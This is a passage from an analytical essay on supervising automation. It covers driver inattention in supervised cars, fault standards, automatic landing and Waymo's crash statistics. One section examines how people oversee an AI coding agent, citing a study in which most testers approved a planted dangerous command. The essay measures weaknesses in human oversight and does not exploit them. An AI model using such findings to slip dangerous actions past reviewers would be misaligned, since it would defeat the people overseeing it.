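The car neither braked for the other 76 drivers nor warned them. They had received more detailed instructions, and the car reminded them to watch the road if they looked away too much. Twenty-one of them, or 28 percent, still crashed into the object while looking at it. Sixty of the 76 had been told in training that the car could not detect objects on the road. Half of those 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel, but nine of them crashed, compared with seven of the other 30.

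Some drivers failed to intervene even after the car had already made a mistake. For 16 of the drivers, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the trip, and six of them did nothing. Five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag a quarter of an hour later.

Most of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the object, or had realised too late that it wouldn't. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reviewed videos of the 76 drivers and found that only those who reported high trust in the car had crashed. Some of them hit the object without touching the wheel. But the drivers rated their trust after the event, so those who crashed may have reported high trust because it explained what they did.

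The crash rate is probably not a good estimate for ordinary roads, because the drivers knew they were in an experiment and had a safety driver in the back seat. A few said hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Victor and colleagues also had no group that drove the whole way manually, so we can't tell how many people would have hit the bag without automation. The experiment does show that looking at the road and holding the wheel aren't enough, because a supervisor also has to believe that she needs to act.

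If *m* were really 28 percent for objects on the road, the car would have to make this kind of error about 3.6 times less often to be as safe with nobody watching as it is with a driver watching. The factor could be far larger for errors that drivers catch more reliably, such as slow drifting on a straight road.

Researchers have also timed how quickly drivers take over from automation, but Pipkorn and colleagues point out that most of these studies used systems that sound an alarm when they need the driver. These studies are a good test of Level 3, but a supervised car may give no alarm, so its driver has to notice the problem before she can respond. *m* includes both the errors she never notices and those she notices too late.

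*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* used a simulator to compare how drivers responded to hazards when they drove manually and when they supervised the automation with their hands off the wheel. When supervising, they made their first manoeuvre later and had less time left before a collision. Most of them acted before the hazard forced them to when they drove manually. Supervision therefore reduced their safety margin, but the experiment doesn't show how often the delay would lead to a crash.

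Other reviews of the driving research disagree about how much drivers' behaviour changes. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) calls highly automated driving "markedly different" from adaptive cruise control, because only the highly automated car lets drivers turn to something else. This is a real step, but it comes from a change in what drivers are allowed to do, and it doesn't show that their attention would drop suddenly if the car improved and their duty stayed the same. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe mixed findings for partial automation, where drivers must still watch. Some researchers found that drivers looked away much more often with the system on, and others did not. Some measured a less suitable mental workload than in manual driving, while others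 measured about the same workload.

### Approving an AI agent's commands

People who write software with AI agents also supervise them, and leave much more detailed records than drivers do. Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. This share rose gradually to over 40 percent among users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between user messages), compared with 5 percent for new users.

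Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many dangerous errors users caught. Users made about a third of the interruptions to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and 17 percent because it was slow or doing too much. In *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of coding sessions, users interrupted 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, with no clear change over time. They also objected to the agent's work after about 46 percent of prompts. These users were clearly paying some attention, but nobody knows how many errors they missed.

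Counting interventions isn't enough to tell how many errors people miss. If people intervene whenever they notice an error, the intervention rate is *e*(1 − *m*), where *e* is the error rate and *m* is the share of errors they miss. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent probably made fewer errors, but interventions would also have fallen if people had begun to miss more of them.

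Researchers can measure *m* directly by planting errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each worked with the agent on a coding task. In each session, researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more other requests.

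The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. They may have been getting tired as well as more trusting. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people were bad at reviewing them. Real users seem to approve commands out of habit, though. They accept 97 percent of individual requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent shows them. This is consistent with the laboratory finding that people supervise better when they help choose the action, although a plan may also contain more to disagree with.

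With *m* this high, human approval adds little safety. An agent that produced 13.6 percent fewer dangerous commands would be as safe without human approval as the tested agent was with it. If the testers had approved every command without reading it, only 16 percent more dangerous commands would have got through. In the early supervised car, by contrast, almost all of the safety came from the driver.

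Supervising an agent is also tiring. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers, those who found monitoring more demanding were more likely to agree that they had approved code they didn't fully understand. Of the developers whose answers the researchers coded, 59 percent said they would grant an agent more autonomy if it had limits, could be observed, or could have its actions undone. One wanted to decide what the agent could access or delete "without having to supervise every action". Such limits reduce the damage a missed error can do, though they don't lower *m*.

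### A slope with too few points

To test whether R rises, researchers need to know *p*, the rate at which *m* grows as errors become rarer. They can estimate it from two versions of a machine that differ only in how often they fail:

p = log(m₂/m₁) / log(e₁/e₂)

None of the experiments described here allows this calculation. The 2014 meta-analysis compared machines that did different amounts of the task, not machines with different error rates. In the experiments by Victor and colleagues, one group of drivers experienced an extra mistake, the drift into the next lane, but that group also had different instructions. Anthropic's testers saw more and more harmless requests before the dangerous one, which resembles a falling error rate, but the longer sessions also made them more tired.

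The evidence fits a gradual decline in supervision better than a sudden failure at some threshold. Users of coding agents give up approvals gradually, and people became less likely to catch the planted commands as sessions went on. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a definition that treats drivers' engagement as a continuum rather than a switch between being in and out of the loop. The main evidence for a threshold, between automation that analyses information and automation that chooses an action, comes from very few experiments. Locating a threshold would take measurements at perhaps five or six error rates, with the supervisor's duty the same at each, because a straight line fits any two measurements.

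It is also unclear whether the slope is steep enough to make R rise. A rise is most plausible while *m* is still tiny, because *m* can then grow many times over. A driver who misses one error in 100,000 can start missing 1,000 times as many and still catch 99 percent. If people already miss 28 percent, *m* can grow by a factor of 3.6 at most, so cutting errors by more than that factor is certain to lower the risk. The dangerous stage for supervised driving may therefore come fairly early, when drivers have stopped expecting errors but the car still makes many.

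An average can also hide large differences between people. An average of 28 percent could mean that every driver misses about a quarter of such objects, or that a quarter of drivers miss nearly all of them and the rest almost none. The risk is the same in both cases, but in the second a carmaker could reduce it a lot by finding the drivers who don't intervene.

### Monitoring the driver

A defender of the continuous path can reply that carmakers don't have to accept whatever level of attention drivers settle into. They can watch the driver with a camera, warn her if she looks away, and switch the automation off if she keeps doing it. The formula strengthens this reply, because monitoring doesn't have to keep *m* constant. Errors fell 100-fold between the early and improved cars in the table, so *m* could have risen 100-fold, to one in 1,000, without causing any more accidents.

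Early monitoring of drivers' attention was fairly crude. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, compared seven carmakers' systems from around 2017. Most judged attention by the steering wheel, and only Cadillac's used a camera pointed at the driver. Tesla's had the most stages of warning. It first showed a message to hold the wheel, added beeps after 15 seconds, and after half a minute slowed the car and withdrew automatic steering for the rest of the trip. Infiniti's seemed not to respond to an inattentive driver.

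In the Gothenburg experiments, drivers who got reminders looked at the road ahead 93 percent of the time between 15 and 10 seconds before the conflict, compared with 76 percent for drivers who didn't. Nobody in the second experiment looked away for more than eight seconds. But more than a quarter of the reminded drivers crashed, so reminders that only get people to look at the road leave much of the problem unsolved.

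Better monitoring might identify drivers who are likely to crash before they do. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) developed a method for this using data from 54 of the same drivers. Pipkorn and colleagues list three warning signs from that work: looking at the road too little, fixing one's gaze on the middle of it, and responding slowly to reminders. A camera that checks only whether the driver's eyes are on the road would therefore not detect someone who was staring straight ahead without taking much in. The method is promising, but it needs testing on many other drivers, since patterns found in 54 people may not hold more widely.

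A software company can also plant fake dangerous commands occasionally and tell the user when she approves one. This would measure *m* continuously and might keep her alert. A carmaker can't easily do the same, because a fake swerve at motorway speed is itself dangerous.

Cabrall and colleagues sorted researchers' advice on keeping supervisors engaged into six groups. About 70 percent or more of the studies they surveyed suggested helping people understand the automation or making better use of information from their surroundings. Fewer than about 5 percent suggested avoiding the supervising role. Victor and colleagues were less optimistic about fixing the role and concluded that a car should either not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that she is driving and the system is only helping.

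A carmaker could follow the second half of that advice by reversing the usual roles. The driver would drive, and the computer would take over only when a camera detected that she had looked away. The computer's errors could then go uncorrected only during those few seconds, rather than during half an hour in which she had nothing to do.

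## What changes in the engineering when the human fallback is removed

Even a driver who misses a quarter of a car's errors catches the rest, so engineers who remove her have to build something that does the same job. They may need only better versions of the parts in a supervised car, or they may need parts and functions that such a car lacks.

### What an attentive driver is worth

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for dealing with electronic faults, first published in 2011, includes a score for what the driver contributes. Engineers imagine a fault, such as a steering computer shutting down, in a particular driving situation and score three things. Severity runs from 0 (no injuries) to 3 (possible deaths). Exposure runs from 0 to 4, depending on how often cars are in that situation. Controllability runs from 0 to 3, with a higher score meaning that the driver, or someone else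 involved, is less likely to be able to avert the harm.

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) gives a rule for combining the scores, which is to add them if none is zero. A total of 10 puts the hazard at ASIL D, the strictest "automotive safety integrity level", while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A hazard with a lower total needs only ordinary quality management.

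Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, applied the method for the US road safety regulator to a system that keeps a car in its lane. In one of their cases, a car on a divided highway is travelling at 100 to 130 kilometres an hour when the system steers too little, and the car leaves the road and hits something solid. Severity is 3 because people could die, and exposure is 4 because cars spend more than a tenth of their time in such conditions. If the driver isn't paying attention, controllability is 3:

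3 + 4 + 3 = 10, or ASIL D

With an attentive driver, the worst rating Becker and colleagues gave this hazard was B. The crash is just as severe and the road just as common, so the difference has to come from a controllability score of 1:

3 + 4 + 1 = 8, or ASIL B

For this hazard, then, an attentive driver lowers the score by two points, which moves the hazard from ASIL D to ASIL B. ASIL B allows one dangerous hardware failure in 10 million hours, and ASIL D allows one in 100 million. If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year, that is 40 failures a year at ASIL B and four at ASIL D. So far this looks like a difference of degree, and a half-attentive driver might score 2, which would put the hazard at ASIL C.

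The rating also rises before Level 3. Becker and colleagues rated five hazards at every SAE level, with two versions of Level 2, one designed to keep the driver engaged and one that lets the driver disengage. With an engaged driver, four hazards were rated B and the fifth, steering too hard, was rated D. With a disengaged driver, all five were rated D, and they stayed there through Levels 3, 4 and 5. These ratings put the leap inside Level 2, at the point where designers can no longer count on the driver's attention, rather than between Levels 2 and 3, where the International Transport Forum had expected it. A carmaker that took the experiments on inattentive supervisors seriously would therefore have to build even its supervised car to the highest rating.

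ASIL D is the highest rating in ISO 26262, so the ratings can't show any further difference between a car with a driver on standby and a car with no driver. Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in the standard on how to score controllability for automated vehicles, so they gave Levels 4 and 5 a score of 3, the most cautious choice.

### After the fault

An ASIL limits how often a function may fail, but designers must also decide what happens after a failure. Schildbach points out a tacit assumption in ISO 26262 that a car is safe once it has detected a faulty function and switched it off. This is reasonable for cruise control with a driver at the wheel, but switching off the steering in a driverless car on a motorway would cause an accident. He expected the standard's second edition, due in 2018, to address this by considering whether a function stays available.

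*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes two requirements for turning an existing car model into a driverless one. Existing parts, such as the steering and brakes, must meet stricter ratings than their makers designed them for, and no single fault may stop the car from reaching a minimal risk condition. Engineers can meet the first requirement by improving the parts, but that isn't enough for the second if the car relies on a single steering motor.

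Suppose a steering motor fails on average once in 10 million hours. In the same fleet of a million cars, with one motor each, about 40 cars a year lose their steering. A motor ten times as reliable cuts this to four. If every car instead has two of the original motors, there are about 80 motor failures a year, but a car loses its steering only if the second motor fails before the car has stopped. If stopping takes a minute and the motors fail independently, this would happen in the fleet about once in seven million years.

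Real steering motors are never fully independent. If two motors share a cable, and one failure in 100 disables both, the fleet will lose a car's steering nearly once a year. Most of the engineering work therefore goes into keeping the motors independent. ISO 26262 encourages this by letting two sufficiently independent parts each have a lower rating than one part doing the job alone.

A second copy of the software is much less useful than duplicate hardware, because it makes the same mistakes as the first. Schildbach cites evidence that even versions written by separate teams tend to contain the same errors. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, but a camera in perfect working order may still fail to recognise an overturned lorry. An attentive driver can often correct this mistake.

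Two later standards address some of these issues. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. UL 4600 calls for makers of autonomous products to provide a safety case that includes evidence about the fallback, but it doesn't prescribe how to build the fallback.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes scoring the machine instead of the driver. Its "transferability" score measures how reliably a car can hand over to its own fallback before a fault becomes dangerous. At T0 the handover is seamless, with full backup, and at T1 it is reliable but the car loses some function. At T2 the fallback works only in some conditions and may just stop the car in its lane, and at T3 there is no usable fallback. The score depends on the fault, the place and the traffic,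 so a car designed for T1 might reach only T2 where parked vans block the shoulder. The maker would then have to qualify its claim, collect more evidence or keep the car off such roads.

This supports the continuous view because it treats the machine's fallback as having grades, as the driver's did. But Shinde and colleagues leave others to decide which grade is good enough when no one is in the driver's seat.

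### Automatic landing

Aircraft designers faced a similar problem decades earlier with airliners that land themselves in fog. Under EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* (2022), a landing system is fail-passive if a fault causes no significant upset but the pilot has to take over. It is fail-operational if the rest of the system can complete the landing after a fault.

A typical fail-passive system has two autopilots that check each other. If they disagree, there is no way to tell which is wrong, so the system disconnects. Adding a third autopilot, which may be identical to the other two, allows two to outvote a faulty one and continue the landing. The aircraft is then fail-passive for the rest of the landing, because only two autopilots are left. Another common arrangement is two autopilots, each with its own fault monitor, so that only the faulty one disconnects.

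When the pilot is no longer the fallback, an automatic landing system is allowed to fail far less often. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) lets a fail-passive system, which relies on the pilot to take over, lose automatic control below the decision height in up to one in 1,000 approaches. The decision height is the height at which a pilot must abandon the landing unless she can see enough to continue. For a fail-operational system, total loss close to the ground must be "extremely remote", which in European aircraft certification generally means no more than about one in 10 million per flight hour. The units differ, but the second requirement is thousands of times stricter. The requirement to detect faults is almost the same for both, since even a fail-passive system must detect and neutralise every fault that isn't extremely remote before it upsets the aircraft. A fail-operational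 system must also be able to complete the landing after a fault.

Each kind of system has its own visibility limits. The table combines the equipment listed in EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.113 Installed equipment* (2022) with the distances in EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-SPA* (2022).

| Decision height | Landing system | Lowest visibility along the runway |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 99 feet | Fail-passive is enough | 175 m |
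| Below 50 feet | Fail-operational, though the pilot may be the one who finishes, using a head-up display | 125 m, or 75 m if steering along the runway is also fail-operational |
| None | Fail-operational and fully automatic | 125 m, or 75 m as above |

The extra 50 metres let the pilot see well enough to keep the aircraft straight if a fail-passive system stops steering it along the runway. An aircraft with fail-passive runway steering can still go as low as 75 metres if its makers proved during certification that it could. The UK CAA's *AMC5 SPA.LVO.100 Low visibility operations* adopted the same limits from October 2025, and the FAA (2012) used the same three distances in a slightly different arrangement.

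EASA also recognises designs in between. A "super fail-passive" system has extra automatic features and may operate in lower visibility than an ordinary fail-passive one, but only on aircraft that are slow and easy to manoeuvre near the ground. In the hybrid system in the second row, if the automatic landing system fails, the pilot completes the landing with separate guidance. Because the pilot is the backup channel, EASA doesn't accept this system for landings with no decision height.

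Regulators used to sort these landings into Categories IIIa, IIIb and IIIc. According to AIN's *Draft AC Reflects Changes to IFR Approaches* (2026), the FAA dropped the three labels in 2011, and EASA no longer uses them either. The limits now depend on the aircraft's equipment and its operator's approval. This precedent strongly supports critics of a single scale, because the regulators gave up the numbered categories but kept the distinction between fail-passive and fail-operational systems.

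Automatic landing is a limited model for driverless cars because the system must handle faults without crew intervention only briefly. Above the "alert height", normally between 100 and 300 feet, the crew usually respond to a fault by abandoning the landing, while below it they ignore the fault and continue. An airliner descending at 700 feet a minute covers the last 300 feet in about 26 seconds, whereas a driverless car needs a safe response available throughout every trip.

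### What must be there before the driver leaves

The table lists what a car needs if nobody can take over.

| Function | In a supervised car | In an unsupervised car | Can engineers add it gradually? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting its own limits | The driver notices the fog or the dirty camera | The car notices in time to act | Yes, if the car stays out of conditions it can't yet recognise |
| Performing the fallback | The driver takes over | The car finds a safe place and stops there | Yes, one kind of road at a time |
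| Braking | The driver presses the pedal | A second way to brake | Its strength can vary, but it has to be there |
| Steering | The driver turns the wheel | A second motor, or some other way to steer | Only a slow car can do without it |
| Power | The driver can usually still steer and brake | A second supply that lasts until the car has stopped | Its capacity can vary, but it has to be there |
| Computing | The driver decides what to do | A second computer that can stop the car | It can be simpler than the main one, but it has to be there |

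The first two functions depend largely on software, and a company can limit where the car goes until they are good enough. The other four depend mostly on hardware that the car either has or lacks.

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) points out that engineers can duplicate only what the car needs after a fault, instead of building full copies as backups. A car that just has to pull over might need different hardware from one that has to finish the trip. A part with another job can also act as a backup. Becker and colleagues note that a car can turn by braking harder on one side, so the brakes might steer the car if the steering motor fails.

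Becker and colleagues also matched designs to levels. A fail-passive system with no backup steering was generally good enough only with an attentive driver. Adding a second way to steer made it suitable up to Level 3, because the car could follow a path it had already calculated while the driver took over. For Levels 4 and 5, they considered only a fail-operational design with duplicate parts of the same type generally suitable, and any other design would need detailed analysis. So a manufacturer can move up the levels in stages, but it has to add hardware at more than one of them.

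### Cars that can sometimes stop themselves

A Level 3 car that can reach a safe stop in some conditions seems to be partly across the boundary. Cars at more than one level can stop in their lane. SAE International mentions Level 2 cars that brake to a halt if the driver stops supervising, and accepts a stop in the car's own path as a possible minimal risk condition at Level 4. The manoeuvre can be the same at both levels, but at Level 4 it has to work without anyone's help.

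Suppose 1,000 driverless cars each run for ten hours a day and each needs its fallback once in 1,000 hours. Across the fleet, the fallback is needed ten times a day. If it works 99 times in 100, it fails about every ten days. If it works 9,999 times in 10,000, it fails about once in three years. Gradual improvement therefore matters a great deal, and no particular percentage marks a threshold.

If the car's fallback fails only on roads without a shoulder, the maker could remove the driver on roads that have one. This is probably the best argument for a gradual route from Level 3 to Level 4, but it applies only to failures that depend on the place, and a single power supply is a weakness on every road.

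### Help from a distance

A robotaxi with remote assistance is still operating unsupervised, though this arrangement also looks like a halfway stage. When the car is stuck at roadworks, someone in an office gives it a new path, but it still waits for a gap and brakes for cyclists by itself. If the connection drops, the car stays where it is and its passengers are delayed.

If a person in the office had to steer or brake to prevent a crash, the mobile network would be part of the braking system and would need a backup like any other part. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car would travel 14 metres during each second of delay.

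Some requests are harder to classify, such as whether the water across a road is shallow enough to drive through. The car can wait for an answer, but a wrong one could kill its passengers. For each kind of request, engineers have to know what the car does if no answer comes and whether it can reject a bad one. A car that can wait safely but would follow any advice still relies on a human for its safety, although the human has time to think.

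The company can employ fewer assistants as its cars need less help, as with operators who share a fleet of aircraft. But from its first trip without a driver, a car must be able to wait safely for help, sometimes for a long time. If a power cut darkens the traffic lights and 200 cars request help at once from ten assistants, who each take a minute per request, the last car waits 20 minutes. A wait that long may be harmless in a side street, but outside a fire station the car could block fire engines.

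### Slower cars and smaller areas

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) observes that designers can trade a system's scope against its level of autonomy. A machine that does less may be able to operate without a human. This is the strongest counter-example to the view that the levels are separate designs, because a company can relax limits on speed or area in arbitrarily small steps.

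In the ISO 26262 calculation, low speed can also compensate for the lack of a driver. If a driverless shuttle is so slow that a crash would cause only light or moderate injuries, severity falls to 1. The total is then 1 + 4 + 3 = 8, or ASIL B, the same rating as the fast car with an attentive driver.

Low speed can also remove the need for some of the backup hardware. Suppose a car's only steering motor fails as it enters a bend, the wheels straighten, and the car immediately brakes at *a*. From a speed of *v*, it travels v²/2a before it stops. Over that distance, a bend of radius *R* curves away from it by roughly

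drift = v⁴ / (8a²R)

If a car loses its steering on a bend of 500 metres' radius and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it drifts 5 centimetres before stopping from 30 kilometres an hour, 77 centimetres from 60 and almost 6 metres from 100. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 80 centimetres to spare on each side, so it could stay in its lane without backup steering at speeds up to about 60 kilometres an hour. On a bend of 100 metres' radius, the limit would be about 40. Any delay in braking would lower both limits.

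The company could therefore raise its speed limit from 30 to 60 in small steps, using the same car. To reach 70 on the same road, the car would need another way to steer. Expanding the area is easier, because a car that is safe after a fault in one district already has most of the hardware it needs for another district with similar roads and speeds.

A carmaker can move gradually from supervised to unsupervised driving if it fits every backup from the start and sells the car as a supervised product until the software is ready. Its customers would then pay for parts that add little while they are still driving. If it leaves those parts out to save money, the cars it has already sold will probably always need a driver on the motorway, because a software update can't add missing hardware such as a second power supply.

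## Whether supervised experience proves unsupervised safety

A carmaker that has fitted every backup still has to decide when its software is good enough to drive alone. The crash record from supervised driving, the obvious evidence, measures the software and the supervisor together, because a crash happens only when neither prevents it. This is true even of the largest fleet, which has driven billions of supervised miles.

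Suppose a company's cars crash once every 5 million supervised miles, and drivers miss 1 percent of the machine's dangerous errors. For every crash, the machine makes 100 dangerous errors, and drivers correct 99 of them. If the company removes the drivers and changes nothing else, all 100 errors become crashes, and the cars crash once every 50,000 miles. This calculation solves the risk formula R = e × m for *e*, the rate of dangerous errors, and the result depends heavily on *m*, the share of errors that drivers miss.

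| Dangerous errors the driver misses (*m*) | Errors behind each supervised crash | Miles per crash without a driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 percent | 100 | 50,000 |
| 10 percent | 10 | 500,000 |

The same supervised record therefore fits driverless cars that differ a hundredfold in safety. Waymo's published safety data imply that human drivers in its cities have a crash that sets off an airbag about once every 620,000 miles. If the hypothetical crashes were that severe, even the best car in the table would be slightly worse than an average driver. Using the 28 percent of drivers who hit the object in the Gothenburg experiments as the failure rate for supervisors would give one crash per 1.4 million miles, which is much better than average.

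An average value of *m* can hide the kinds of error that would cause the most crashes without a driver. Suppose two crashes happen in 10 million supervised miles. One comes from a kind of error that drivers miss half the time, so the system made about two such errors. The other comes from a kind that drivers miss once in 1,000 times, so the system made about 1,000. The crash reports show one crash of each kind, but without a driver the second kind would cause about 500 times as many crashes as the first.

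On the other hand, the calculation overstates the danger if many of the crashes weren't the machine's fault. A supervisor can do little to stop a lorry from running into the back of a car waiting at a red light, so removing her would barely change how often such crashes happen. If half of the crashes in the first example were like this, the driverless cars would crash about once every 100,000 miles instead of every 50,000.

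### How many miles are enough

Counting only driverless miles avoids the problem of the supervisor, but a company needs a great many of them. If crashes happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3, so after *n* miles without a crash the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is

r ≤ 3/n

A company whose cars have driven 3 million miles without a crash can be 95 percent confident only that they crash no more than once per million miles.

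In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same method, if one death occurred, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not realistically prove their cars safe by test driving them before release.

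Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, but they drove those miles while carrying passengers, after Waymo had decided the cars were safe enough. The company still doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

Smaller fleets have the same problem with less serious crashes. On an earnings call in July, Tesla's head of AI said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By the formula, this shows only that notable incidents happen no more than about once every 127,000 miles. The website Live in the Future calculated that a human driver would have had a 34.8 percent chance of covering the same distance without an injury crash.

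Companies can get an answer sooner by counting events that happen more often. Human drivers in Waymo's cities are involved in about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so 800,000 miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet was no worse. But a car could be good at avoiding minor injuries and still make a rare error that kills someone.

Software changes make the relevant sample smaller still. A company that collects 275 million miles over several years will have replaced its software many times, and most of the miles will belong to versions it no longer uses. Waymo combines the miles from all its versions because splitting them would make the statistics too weak. This is a fair way to measure the service's effect on road safety so far, but it can't show that the latest update is safe.

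### From interventions to forecasts

Developers can also study supervisors' interventions, which are far more common than crashes. The simplest statistic is miles per intervention. In reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu counted six "disengagements" in 108,300 miles, or one per 18,050 miles, compared with one per 206 miles the year before. Waymo reported one per 13,219 miles for 2019.

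Baidu's cars probably did not become almost 90 times better in a year and overtake Waymo's. A company can improve its figure by testing on easier roads, and California let each company judge which takeovers had been necessary for safety. As with coding agents, the number of takeovers also falls if supervisors miss more errors.

Replaying each intervention in a simulator is much more informative, because it separates necessary takeovers from cautious ones. The developer leaves the software in control and sees whether the car would have crashed. Suppose that supervisors in the first example intervened 5,000 times in 5 million miles, and that 99 of the replays end in a crash. Adding the one real crash gives 100 crashes, or one per 50,000 miles. The developer has now estimated both the unsupervised crash rate and *m*, which is 1 percent.

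*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports an exercise of this kind, covering 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained driver at the wheel. The cars had 18 real collisions or minor contacts, and simulations predicted 29 more if the drivers hadn't taken over. Waymo would therefore have expected about 2.6 times as many contacts without its drivers. It didn't expect any of the 47 to cause severe injuries.

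The drivers had prevented only about 60 percent of the contacts, far below the 99 percent in the invented example. Many contacts probably began with someone else's mistake, which left little time to react. The result also depends on how well the simulator predicts what other people do. If the simulated cyclist swerves out of the way more readily than a real one would, the forecast will be too low.

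Developers then test the forecast by removing supervisors in stages, a few cars or one district at a time, which quickly exposes a bad forecast. If a company expects one crash per million miles but the true rate is one per 50,000, ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day will together have about one crash every 50 days. If the forecast were right, the chance of a crash in the first 50 days would be only 5 percent.

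Confirming a good forecast takes much longer. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for the police to record in its first million miles without a driver. Across the United States, about 3.3 vehicles per million miles are in crashes that the police record, so an average driver would have roughly a 36 percent chance of doing at least as well over the same distance. The driverless miles were too few to confirm the forecast on their own, but Waymo also presented crash reconstructions and collision-avoidance tests to support the result.

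Developers combine such evidence in a safety case. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether to release a system, and uses crash statistics as a check afterwards. One of its studies recreated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Waymo's software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent of them when it replaced the other driver.

Supervised miles can support many of the claims in a safety case, such as how often the cameras miss a pedestrian. They are least useful for situations a supervisor would never let develop. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) describes an October 2023 crash in San Francisco in which another driver hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The robotaxi dragged the pedestrian 20 feet as it pulled over to the curb. A human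 driver would probably have stayed put. Pulling over is normally a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, and a company could drive millions of miles with safety drivers without finding out that its car would pull over with someone underneath.

### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo's latest comparison covers its driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

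| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent fewer |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo, or in the human's own car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95 percent fewer |

Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The improvement was smallest in front-to-rear crashes, where injuries fell by 48 percent. These include crashes in which another driver hits the Waymo from behind, which the Waymo can only partly prevent by driving better.

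The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same areas. Waymo left out freeways and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury rate, because the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. That adjustment is debatable, since a national estimate may not fit each city. But Waymo did not adjust the airbag figures this way, and they show the same 82 percent reduction.

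The comparison is with everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, so it doesn't show how much safer a Waymo is than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. A study with the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with human drivers of recent models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims. The original comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

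Another limitation is that many of the cars are empty, which leaves fewer people on board to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's California miles are now driven without a passenger. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that the airbag figures improved about as much as the injury figures. That seems a good answer for crashes in general, but the airbag figures don't give the injury rate for trips with a passenger.

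An independent study of roughly 50 million miles found a smaller benefit. It reported 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception, although Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

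Raw crash counts can give the opposite impression from crash rates. In *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, Enrico (2026) reports that Waymo crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, but crashes per mile fell.

Waymo's earlier driverless record has been a good guide to its later one. Waymo (2026) reported 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries at 220 million miles, and 82 percent fewer on the two other measures. Another 50 million miles hardly changed these figures.

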